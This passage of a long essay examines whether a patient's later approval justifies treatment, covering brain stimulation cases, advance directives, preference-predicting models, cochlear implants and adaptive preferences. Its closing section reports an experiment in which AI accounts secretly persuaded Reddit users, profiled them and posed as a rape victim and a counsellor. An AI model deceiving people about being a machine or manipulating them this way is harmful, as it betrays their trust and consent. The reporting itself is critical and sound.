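But this reply applies to every refusal of life-saving treatment, however calm, informed and long-held. Malette, too, could not have judged the decision later if she had died. If that settled the matter, Burt's discussion could never end with the patient getting his way. The reply works better as a reason to treat while there is real doubt about what the patient wants or whether he can decide, which is roughly how the emergency rule already works. In Cowart's case, most of that doubt had gone by the time two psychiatrists examined him. He had been saying the same thing for almost a year, and each further day of waiting meant another day of treatment that nobody could undo.

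The reply also depends less on approval than it seems to. If Cowart had died in 1973, he would never have had his legal career, his marriages and thirty or forty good years. Those years count in favour of treating him whether or not he later approved. A doctor may believe that they mattered more than his refusal, but can't cite Cowart in support, because Cowart considered that argument for most of his life and rejected it.

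## A brain stimulator, and which state of the patient should decide

Deep brain stimulation, unlike Cowart's treatment, acts directly on the brain that the patient uses to judge it. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a stimulator under the skin of the chest sends current through them. Doctors mostly use the treatment for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, a progressive illness that causes tremor, stiffness and slowness. The current can also change a patient's mood and judgement, and most of that effect wears off within a few hours of switching the current off. Doctors can therefore ask a patient the same question with the stimulator on and with it off, and the answers may conflict.

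### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Leentjens and colleagues describe a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's who had had a stimulator for three years. The current let him move, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. Doctors can often stop this kind of mania by turning the current down or using a different contact on the electrode, according to the review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024). Changing the settings restored this man's normal mood and insight, but his Parkinson's symptoms then became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed, and no setting let him move without making him manic.

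That left two options. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks reasonably well. The doctors considered him incompetent while he was manic and competent without stimulation, so they relied on what he said when the stimulator was off. He chose the stimulator and the ward, and was legally committed in accordance with his wishes.

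The thank-you theory justifies commitment by predicting that the patient will be grateful later. This man agreed beforehand, after living in both conditions. If he later demanded to leave the ward, he would be doing so when his doctors thought he was unable to decide.

The philosopher Walter Glannon, whom Richter (2026) quotes in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, finds this paradoxical, because the man used his autonomy to give up the capacity to make later choices, including whether to continue the treatment. But doctors could switch off the stimulator for an afternoon to make him competent again and ask whether he still wanted to stay on the ward, though those hours would be very unpleasant for him. Without such a check, one answer could bind him for the rest of his life, far more than consent to treatment normally does.

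### What each answer is worth

If the doctors had asked him with the stimulator on, and he had said that he felt marvellous and wanted to stay that way, his decision would have been the same. But his answer would have been much weaker evidence that the ward was right for him, because a manic man may well say this whether or not it is. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2024) describes experiments in which stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, where this man had his electrodes, made the emotional responses of people with Parkinson's more positive. Stimulating its lower part also made them readier to take risks. A treatment that makes everything look better to a patient will probably make the treatment look better too. The man is in much the same position as Bob in the model by Carroll and colleagues, except that a doctor can switch the influence off.

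Most patients with a brain stimulator never assess their treatment while it is off. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out that someone on pills decides every day whether to take the next one, often when the last has partly worn off. Someone with a stimulator has to act to stop treatment, and usually considers whether to do so while the stimulator is on.

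A patient whose stimulator is switched off still has Parkinson's disease, which can change personality as stimulation can, so the unstimulated patient is not necessarily the real one. In a small Australian study summarised in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (2023), illness had affected patients' personalities and sense of self, and stimulation helped some of them return to who they had been before. The unstimulated state is an even less reliable guide in depression, for which stimulation is still experimental. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) argues that severe depression itself undermines autonomy, so stimulation is more likely to increase a patient's autonomy than to reduce it. If a doctor switches off a depressed patient's stimulator and asks whether she wants to continue treatment, she may be unable to imagine that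 anything could help.

The Dutch doctors relied on the man's unstimulated answer because he could understand and weigh his options only in that state. This reason didn't require a theory of his true self. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer went further and suggested that he may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it. Richter objects that this is speculation, since it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said. He may simply have found being bedridden unbearable.

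Leentjens returned to the case with two ethicists, Horstkötter and de Wert, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). They hold that stimulation doesn't literally turn a patient into someone else. It can change his *narrative identity*, which includes his values, habits, social roles and understanding of his own life, but so can a divorce or the death of a spouse. For them, the ethical question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. That's a sensible question for most patients, but a manic man may well find his mania liberating.

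Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, instead assess authenticity by a person's values over time. On a view like this, the man's lifelong attitude to debt should count for more than what he says about money this week, whichever state he is in. This works well when mania appears suddenly in a cautious man, but it's less helpful for someone who has had a stimulator for fifteen years and has built a life as the person it helped them become.

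### When both states are competent

The Dutch man was competent in only one state, so choosing which state should decide was fairly easy. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, consider patients who are competent in both states and give different answers. In their invented example, Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's and then develops bowel cancer. She understands everything whether the stimulator is on or off. With it on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she is more confident and willing to have a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

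Meier and D'Sa suggest that doctors offer such patients a chance to decide in each state. If the answers differ, they see five ways to proceed:

1. Follow the answer she gives in her usual state.
2. Follow her latest answer.
3. Follow her earliest answer.
4. Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other.
5. Change the treatments on offer until she picks the same one in both states.

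The first method relies partly on an endorsement forecast. Meier and D'Sa expect patients to accept a decision most readily afterwards if their stimulator has the same settings as when they made it. This is reasonable to consider for Ruth, whose cancer has nothing to do with her stimulator. The forecast wouldn't have helped the Dutch man, because he was deciding which state would be his usual one, and he might have come to approve of either.

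The doctors would probably learn most by showing Ruth her own reasons. She might read them and realise that she had refused the harder operation only because everything looked hopeless that day. But patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, and Ruth has to read her notes with the stimulator either on or off. If she still gives different answers with it on and off, the doctors can't settle the matter by asking her in a neutral state, because she doesn't have one. The method also takes a lot of clinicians' time, since they have to wait between interviews for the stimulation to take effect or wear off.

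Changing the options avoids the problem when it works, but doctors don't always have another treatment to offer, and the Dutch man's doctors had no third option. Meier and D'Sa don't say which method is best, because that would require choosing a theory of authenticity. They insist that a competent patient may refuse to have her stimulator adjusted without losing her right to decide about her treatment. They also warn against switching off a stimulator that treats a psychiatric illness when the patient could become dangerous or extremely distressed.

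### How often stimulation changes people

Ethicists may have given personality change more attention than is justified by how often it occurs. Pugh and colleagues cite a review by Gilbert and others in which only 12.5% of the first-hand studies provided significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity or related traits.

The best recent evidence is fairly reassuring. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked people with Parkinson's before surgery to name the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. Patients and their care partners separately rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery, and again six and twelve months after it. Among the 49 pairs who finished, 23 patients reported a substantial increase in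 at least one of their three characteristics at six months, and four reported a substantial decrease. Care partners reported a substantial increase for 21 patients and a substantial decrease for four.

Merner and colleagues think it unlikely that patients were just justifying the surgery to themselves, because so much time had passed. That isn't very convincing, since people can go on justifying a decision for years. The care partners' agreement is better evidence, though they had hopes for the operation too. The study had no comparison group without surgery.

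In other studies, patients and the people around them disagree about how the patient changed. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (2023) found that patients, caregivers and clinicians rated the patient's personality similarly before surgery. Afterwards, the caregivers' and clinicians' ratings were significantly worse, while the patients' own had hardly changed. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 patients and their relatives to look back, typically about four years after stimulation began. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less so (the paper's summary gives four). The group was small and relied on memory, and a tired spouse isn't a neutral judge of agreeableness. But if patients can miss changes that everyone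 around them notices, their approval may rest on a mistaken idea of what the treatment did.

Even when stimulated patients differ from others, the stimulator may not be the cause. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 patients who had stimulators with 23 who took only medication. The stimulated patients were less extraverted, which was the only personality difference between the groups. But they had lived with Parkinson's for about twice as long, 17 years against 8.7, and nobody had tested them before surgery.

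### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

The Dutch man could make his decision because doctors could switch his mania off. Someone with bipolar disorder has to wait for an episode to end, but can then decide about the next one. A *self-binding directive* is a document in which a person agrees to be overruled during a future episode of illness. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero Dworkin used as his example of binding oneself.

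In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent the 20,134 people on its mailing list an online questionnaire that asked about self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of the illness. Of these, 719 (77%) thought such a directive was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against it.

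The published summary stresses a higher figure, 82%, which is the share in favour among the 565 people who gave usable written reasons. Undecided people were much less likely to give reasons, so 77% is the fairer number. Even that may be too high. Only about 6% of the mailing list completed the survey, including carers, and the question opened with the claim that "some people think" the statement is a good idea. The question was also about respecting an advance care plan during an episode, and it did not mention force.

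Many supporters knew from experience what it is like to be detained. Of the 463 who explained why they were in favour, 165 (36%) had been detained under mental health law, compared with 16 of the 65 opponents (25%). Nearly nine in ten supporters gave the same main reason, that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. One respondent who already had such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

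Among the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Twenty-six objected that their thinking when unwell is still valid. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive, and that they did far more damage when depressed, but that no psychiatrist would believe this. The same number thought that overruling people could violate their rights or was disrespectful. One of them wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human."

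The respondents were presumably well when they completed the questionnaire, so the survey mostly records what well people think about their ill selves. Asking the Dutch man only with his stimulator off would introduce the same bias. But many respondents had been through several episodes and knew from experience what they were like. Also, if a person with bipolar disorder is treated under a directive and later thinks the treatment was wrong, she can rewrite the directive before the next episode.

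### What happens when the patient objects

The Netherlands has had legal rules for self-binding directives since 2008. Anyone aged 16 or over who has mental capacity can write one with the professional treating them, and an independent physician must confirm their capacity. The directive must state when compulsory treatment should start, what kind of care the person wants, how long it may last, how long the document is valid and whom to contact (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*).

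If the patient objects during an episode, the directive is still meant to apply, but staff can't enforce it until a second, independent psychiatrist has reviewed the case and a judge has authorised the treatment. This protects the patient against a badly written document or a hospital that is too quick to treat. But the process can take more than four weeks, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a 2023 comparison of three European countries. People write directives to get treatment before an episode does much damage, and in a month a manic person can spend a lot of money. An interview study from the same year, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few Dutch patients complete a directive and that compulsory care is rarely based on one.

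Dutch doctors can also seek compulsory treatment without a directive. In that case, the judge checks that the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and that the treatment is proportionate and a last resort (*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, 2025).

The hardest case is a patient who objects early in an episode, while she can still decide. Meier and D'Sa note that under the law of England and Wales, an earlier decision can't bind a patient who has capacity. If doctors wait to apply her directive until she has clearly lost capacity, they may be too late to prevent the harm, but if they act sooner, they overrule a competent adult. Some writers would let a directive apply whether or not the person still has capacity. Most of Gergel's respondents seem to have assumed that a person would lose capacity before the directive applied and that the loss would be obvious.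 Only 12 of the 565 raised a concern about this. One undecided respondent had been unwell several times, sometimes unable to make decisions and sometimes perfectly able to.

### Predicting what a patient would have said

Most people never write a directive. When an incapacitated patient has left no instructions, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives guessed patients' answers to hypothetical treatment questions. They were right only 68% of the time, and did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed the subject with them beforehand.

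William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that assuming every elderly patient wanted what most elderly patients want was as accurate as asking the patient's chosen representative. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use survey data to estimate what someone with a given patient's characteristics would choose. Sharadin worried that this kind of model could change patients' preferences.

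Critics objected that this was the wrong kind of evidence. A woman may refuse dialysis for reasons of her own, and a statistic about women of her age doesn't reflect those reasons even when it predicts her choice correctly. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor, a large language model trained further on material from the individual patient, such as past treatment decisions, medical records, emails and social media posts. They argued that this was technically feasible and could be more accurate than group statistics. They had not tested it, so they had no accuracy figure to compare with the relatives' 68%.

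More personal data isn't necessarily more relevant, since someone can write ten thousand emails without mentioning ventilators. A language model can still produce a confident answer in the patient's style, with plausible reasons, and a frightened family may find it hard to disagree. The choice of training data can also affect the answer. Suppose a developer trained a model on everything the Dutch man had written since his operation. Manic people often write a lot, so the model might mostly reflect what he wanted when he was manic. The developer would have to decide which messages to include, and would then be choosing between the man's two states without asking him.

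These models estimate a *standing preference*, what the patient already wants and would say now if she could speak. The treatment can't have influenced data collected before it, but it may change the approval that an endorsement forecast predicts. For Andrea Rubin, the burn survivor, an accurate preference predictor would have predicted refusal, as her friends did, and her later approval of the treatment wouldn't make that prediction wrong.

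Researchers could check the models by asking recovered patients what they would have chosen at the time. Asking whether the treatment was right would measure later endorsement instead. But recovered patients may find it hard to say what they would have chosen without being influenced by how well things turned out, so it would be safer to start earlier. Before a risky operation, or between episodes of bipolar disorder, researchers could record what people want done if they lose capacity, and store the models' predictions without showing them to the patients or their doctors. Patients who lost capacity and recovered could then say what they would have wanted and, separately, whether the decision was right.

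In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients say beforehand that they would want a month on a ventilator, and 85 say so after surviving one. A model meant to predict what patients want before treatment should predict 60. If developers scored it against the later answers, they would train it to predict 85, and its predictions would include the treatment's effect on patients' preferences as if patients had held those preferences all along.

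## Deaf infants, a clown's broken legs and adaptive preferences

Researchers can ask an adult what she wants before an operation and compare it with what she says afterwards. They can't do this with a baby born deaf, who has no wishes about an operation yet. The baby's parents may have to decide whether the baby should get a *cochlear implant*, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve electrically and helps deaf people perceive speech. Doctors generally expect the best results with spoken language if a child gets the implant before three, so the parents have to decide before the child can give an opinion. According to Howard, nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so most of the people making this decision have never been deaf.

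Harman uses the decision to raise a puzzle about the reasoning that persuaded her to stay in and work on a paper. She imagines the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie. They have deaf friends who value deaf culture and don't wish they had grown up hearing. If the parents leave Stevie deaf, they will love the man he becomes and won't wish he were someone else. They will be glad of their choice, so it seems they should leave him deaf. But if they choose the implant, they will love the man he becomes in that case too, so by the same reasoning they should choose the implant.

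Harman thinks it is entirely reasonable for parents to be glad their son grew up deaf. They can accept that his life would have gone better with hearing and still not wish for it, because they would then have had a son with a completely different character. This leaves the puzzle of why their preference is no guide to what they should do while Stevie is still a baby.

### Why reasonable gladness can mislead

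Harman responds by rejecting Reflection for Desires, the principle that people should already prefer what they expect to reasonably prefer later. A similar principle for beliefs is much more plausible. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will reasonably think it 70% likely that a colleague lied, you should probably think so today. Beliefs are always meant to be true, and whether he lied won't change overnight.

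Preferences have no such fixed aim, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. Stevie's parents don't yet love the deaf man or the hearing man he might become, so they can't use that love as a reason now. Harman makes a similar point about a terrible ordeal that changes someone's character. It may later be reasonable for the person to be glad they went through it, but it could still be unreasonable to want it to happen next month.

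Harman also rejects the weaker conclusion that if the parents will be glad whatever they choose, either choice is reasonable. The fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby will be glad whether she has it now or waits, but having it now would still be unreasonable, because her life will go much better if she waits.

Choosing whichever option would make someone more glad afterwards doesn't work either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has the child anyway, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent. She would therefore be far more glad if she made the worse choice.

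Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad is usually good evidence, as it was in the case of her paper. It stops being good evidence if she can see that her gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading information. The same is true if the gladness would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

Howard objects that these last two exceptions exclude most of the decisions parents would want a forecast for. Piano lessons and camping trips also shape who a child becomes. Parents could still use the reasoning to defend an early bedtime, but not many decisions more important than that.

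### The clown's father

Howard's own test begins with a supposedly true story from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, he said, "my father, bless him, broke my legs", so that he would walk comically. The clown seems to endorse what his father did. Howard imagines a father in that family who had been through the same thing, was glad of it, and correctly predicted that his son would be glad too. Hardly anyone would think this justified breaking the boy's legs.

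On Harman's account, the forecasts made by the clown's father and by Stevie's parents both fail because each son may be unable to identify with the person he would otherwise have been. Howard wants to distinguish the two cases, and proposes predicting what the child's attitude would be after each option, then discounting any approval that may not be reasonable.

The son will be glad whether or not his father breaks his legs. But if his father breaks them, the son may be glad only because he has made the best of having few other careers open to him. There is no such reason to doubt his gladness if his father leaves his legs alone, so the father should not break them.

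Howard also states a stricter principle. A forecast justifies a decision if the person would both reasonably be glad of it and reasonably have regretted the alternative. This works for Harman's paper, because she would have regretted going to the film. It doesn't settle the clown's case, as Howard acknowledges in a footnote, because the son wouldn't regret either choice. It also gives no answer for Milo, the boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth* who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out, or for Stevie, who would probably be glad either way. Howard concludes only that Stevie's parents must decide on other grounds, not that both choices are fine.

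Harman had considered nearly the same principle and left it open. She worried that if people can be reasonably attached to a worse outcome, they might also be reasonably averse to a better one, and then their regret would be misleading. She couldn't find a clear example. Dax Cowart may be one, if his later decades outweighed his pain but he was still reasonable to wish the doctors had stopped.

### When 90% approve of one choice and 88% of the other

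Suppose researchers follow two similar groups of children, one whose parents chose a treatment and one whose parents declined it. As adults, 90% of the first group approve of their parents' decision, and so do 88% of the second. Anyone who surveyed only the treated group might think the 90% approval settled the question, without knowing that approval was almost as high in the untreated group.

Howard's stricter principle requires knowing how each child would have felt about both choices. The surveys can't provide this, because nobody grows up twice. For 100 children, the answers might combine like this:

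| | Would approve of no treatment | Would regret no treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would approve of treatment | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Would regret treatment | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Here the principle supports treating the 10 children who would approve only of treatment, and not treating the 8 who would approve only of being left alone. It gives no answer for the other 82. The four inner numbers are a guess, but the totals require that between 78 and 88 children would approve of both. So the principle supports treatment for 2 to 12 children and opposes it for 0 to 10, and the parents don't know which group their child is in.

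Following a rule to choose the option with the higher approval rate would mean treating all 100 children because of a gap of two percentage points. Even with 1,000 adults in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Both choices are also final, and Gilbert and Ebert found that people tend to like what they can't exchange, which could be raising both approval rates.

Comparing the groups is much more useful when their approval rates are far apart. If only 40% of the untreated adults approved, at least 50 of the 100 children would approve of treatment and regret going without it. The 90% figure is the same in both examples, so the parents can't tell from it alone which one matches their situation.

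### Sour grapes

Howard's verdict on the clown depends on the idea of adaptive preferences, from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster saw a problem here for utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, keeping them from him does him no harm by that standard. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him.

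The philosopher Martha Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that Elster defines adaptive preferences quite narrowly, as those formed through a process that the person neither controls nor notices. This excludes preferences that someone changes by deliberately training himself to want less or by learning from experience. Elster thought that preferences learned from experience tend to last, while adaptive ones can reverse with the circumstances, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving there. Checking for a reversal is useful when circumstances can change back, but it can't be done for the clown, because nobody can give him the legs he would have had.

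Howard likes Elster's definition because it doesn't require anyone to claim that walking comically is worse than walking normally. Even a father who thinks clowning is the best profession has to admit that he is breaking the boy's legs to close off other options. He should therefore suspect that his son's approval might be adaptive.

But the same is true of many ordinary upbringings. A girl who trains as a gymnast for thirty hours a week also loses options, and her later approval might also be adaptive. If that possibility alone is enough to discount approval, many parents could not rely on forecasts that their children will approve. Most people would condemn the clown's father much more readily than the gymnast's parents because he injured his son so badly. That is a judgement about what is good for a child, not about how the child's preferences formed.

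Nussbaum makes a similar criticism of Elster. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish when they find they can't, and are probably better off. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and adjusted that ambition. These changes have the same structure as the fox's, but there's nothing wrong with them. She thinks that explaining what is wrong in other cases requires an account of the central goods people have a right to, such as health, bodily integrity and equal treatment.

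One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln, who didn't protest when women got less pay than men for heavier work, because she saw no prospect of changing it. Nussbaum also cites the economist Amartya Sen's discussion of a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows tended to be especially deprived of health care and food, but only 2.5% of them rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 45.6% of widowers, so a government that relied on these answers would have given the men priority for medical care.

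Serene Khader changes the definition further in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She denies that adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious, or that people must have downgraded an option they couldn't have. On her account, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- the person formed it in conditions that don't support such flourishing;
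- the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

Her third condition is a forecast of what someone would think later. Women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh show how such a forecast can come true. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme came to their village. Afterwards they demanded clean water and wouldn't have chosen to go back. The programme had changed the standards by which they judged it, but there is also good evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, because a doctor can check whether a woman is malnourished.

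### Dismissing what disabled people say

People disagree about whether there is any comparable evidence that a deaf person is badly off. Someone who is sure there is can dismiss deaf adults who say they are content by calling their contentment adaptive. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, criticises treating a deaf person's preference for her own life this way. The danger is that nothing deaf adults say can then count against the belief that deafness is bad, because their complaints confirm it and their contentment is put down to adaptation. A psychiatrist makes the same mistake if he takes a patient's ingratitude as proof that the patient is still ill.

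The label also assumes that being deaf is worse than being hearing, which is disputed. The fox's change of mind is suspicious because he wanted the grapes first and then failed to get them. Many deaf adults never wanted to be hearing, so their preference isn't suspect for that reason.

In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. One account concerns autonomy and the other well-being, and both require a critic to look at the particular case. Some disabled people's preferences may still be adaptive, as anyone's may be.

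Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy, and holds that only the first kind are irrational. Suppose a deaf man has never had an interpreter at medical appointments and says he doesn't mind. A hospital shouldn't treat his answer as a reason not to provide one, but it needn't conclude that he is irrational or wrong about how his life is going.

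Howard replies that Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that leaving him deaf would significantly reduce his options. Deafness makes some goals harder to reach, but when it makes them impossible, the cause is often how other people and institutions treat deaf people. Howard cites Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where deafness was not a disability from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth. If Stevie would have about as many options either way, his mother has little reason to call his later approval adaptive.

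This answer depends on how we count options. Even in a society that treats deaf people perfectly, deafness rules out some options, such as hearing music as hearing people do, while being hearing rules out others, such as growing up as a deaf member of a deaf community. Deciding whether Stevie has fewer options requires judging which ones matter, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that judgment.

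### The disagreement about deafness

In *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, Crawley (2022) calls the two main positions the *bad-difference view*, which is roughly that disability makes a person worse off, and the *mere-difference view*, which is that it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016), most philosophers who wrote about well-being took the bad-difference view for granted for a long time.

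Harman thinks that deafness limits a person's life in important ways and that the distinctive experiences it offers, such as deaf culture, don't make up for this. She accepts that prejudice causes some of the burdens but holds that most have other causes. In her view, some of these can't be removed, while others persist because people give too little thought to what deaf people need. Howard replies that such a comparison needs much more argument than Harman gives, and doesn't see enough reason to believe that Stevie's life as a whole would go better with an implant.

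Some deaf people also object to what the decision expresses. In *Sound and Fury*, a 2000 documentary about families facing this choice, a man tells his mother, "I didn't know you didn't accept deafness until now." Harman responds that one can value deaf people as they are, and not wish them different, while choosing hearing for a baby whom deafness hasn't yet shaped. Her position is consistent, though it may not be very comforting to people who see the implant as a rejection.

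People who agree about whether deafness is a disadvantage can still disagree about implants. An implant requires surgery and doesn't give a child ordinary hearing. Doctors often measure its success by spoken language, while deaf advocates ask whether the child has full access to some language, spoken, signed or both. A parent who thinks deafness is a disadvantage might decline an implant if it would delay the child's learning any language properly, and a parent who thinks it is a mere difference might choose one because nobody in the family can sign. Howard describes a deaf single mother who has good reasons to raise her son in sign language and may reasonably decline an implant, even if she thinks he would benefit most from having one.

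Later gladness doesn't settle the disagreement for either side. A deaf adult's gladness doesn't prove that his life is as good as a hearing one would have been. Harman explains why it doesn't, but that explanation gives no reason to think that his life is worse. The same is true for an adult who is glad to have her implant.

### Choices nobody can know in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some choices are difficult in an even more basic way. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A childless woman can't know what parenthood would be like for her, so Paul argues that she can't assign it a value and compare it with staying childless. Parenthood may also change her values, and standard decision theory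 has no rule for how much weight to give the values she would have afterwards.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that an AI system can't make this woman's choice rational by predicting her feelings from thousands of parents' accounts, even if it has no biases and draws correct conclusions from all existing data. One reason is that there is no common scale of value. If one parent rates parenthood at 50 and another at 80, a third person can't interpret these numbers unless something links their scales to hers. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to interpret but much less precise.

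Villiger's main argument applies to a personalised predictor of the kind that Earp and colleagues proposed for patients. Suppose its data show that the woman watches a lot of baby videos. It can use this to predict how much she would value parenthood only on the assumption that people who watch such videos tend to like being parents, so the prediction rests on what parenthood was worth to other people. If the predictor instead uses only patterns in her own past, it has no data on parenthood. Either way, Villiger says, she doesn't learn what parenthood would be worth to *her*.

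That seems too strict, since nearly all evidence about unfamiliar things comes from other people. Earlier in the same paper, Villiger accepts that someone who has never had an allergic reaction to shellfish can use other people's descriptions to judge how bad one would be. Parenthood varies more from person to person than an allergic reaction does, so the forecast should be less certain, but that's a difference of degree. The point about weighing present against future values is stronger. If a woman loves her evenings out and would come to love staying in, she can't learn from even a perfect forecast whether her present or future preferences should count for more.

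*Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) uses the example of a mysterious box to illustrate the case for relying on testimony. Everyone who has opened the box reports an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, and they all seem to be living fuller lives. A person can rationally decide to open the box on this evidence, even though she has no idea what the experience will be like.

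Harman also reports that loving her own child felt much as she had imagined, though parenthood brought a new kind of joy. Before becoming a parent, she had loved a sister seven years younger partly as a parent would, and had grown to love a close friend's baby while watching the friend raise it. Paul claims that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood will be like, so even one honest exception counts against the claim, although Harman's memory of what she expected may have changed afterwards. Harman adds that parents who found the experience astonishing shouldn't assume everyone does.

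Cowart mistakenly believed that life as a blind man wouldn't be worth living, which shows how badly a person can go wrong without such evidence. When Robert Burt asked how many blind people Cowart had met, he was assuming that they could have told Cowart some of what he didn't know.

Testimony has the same weakness that Harman found in gladness. A mother who says that her life is better for having had her son may only mean that she can't wish she hadn't had him. Harman advises asking for her reasons. If she can describe what she gained, what she lost and what her life would probably have been like otherwise, her judgement deserves much more weight.

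The same advice suits parents deciding about an implant, who are in some ways better placed to follow it than Paul's childless woman. Their baby has no settled values yet that a forecast could ignore, and Howard points out that the parents can learn from other people's accounts without ever knowing what being deaf is like. They could ask adults who grew up with implants, and adults who grew up deaf without them, whether they could follow the conversation at family meals, how old they were when they could first use a language easily, and how they made friends at school. An AI system could help them find and compare many such answers. If it reported only that 90% of one group were glad, it would leave out most of what the parents need to know.

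## AI persuasion and the approval of people who were persuaded

An AI system that helps parents compare other people's experiences could also steer them towards one choice, and they might be grateful for the advice. Most research on how well AI changes people's minds has used volunteers who knew they were in a study. In April 2025, users of an online forum learned that researchers had secretly tested AI persuasion on them.

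### The experiment on r/changemyview

r/changemyview is a forum with almost four million users on the website Reddit. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster can award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts that joined these discussions with comments written by AI.

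*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that they assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies came from language models that saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a model judged them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner.

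The AI's personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, its generic ones 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%. The rate for human replies was 3%, but that counts every direct reply, even hasty ones. The analysis also covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded those that had since disappeared. Even so, the generic and personalised replies did better than about 96% of the forum's most experienced arguers.

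A delta is a kind of approval, since the poster publicly credits someone with changing their mind. But these posters didn't know that the commenter was a machine, or that it might have profiled them. Some accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed some personal identity of this kind.

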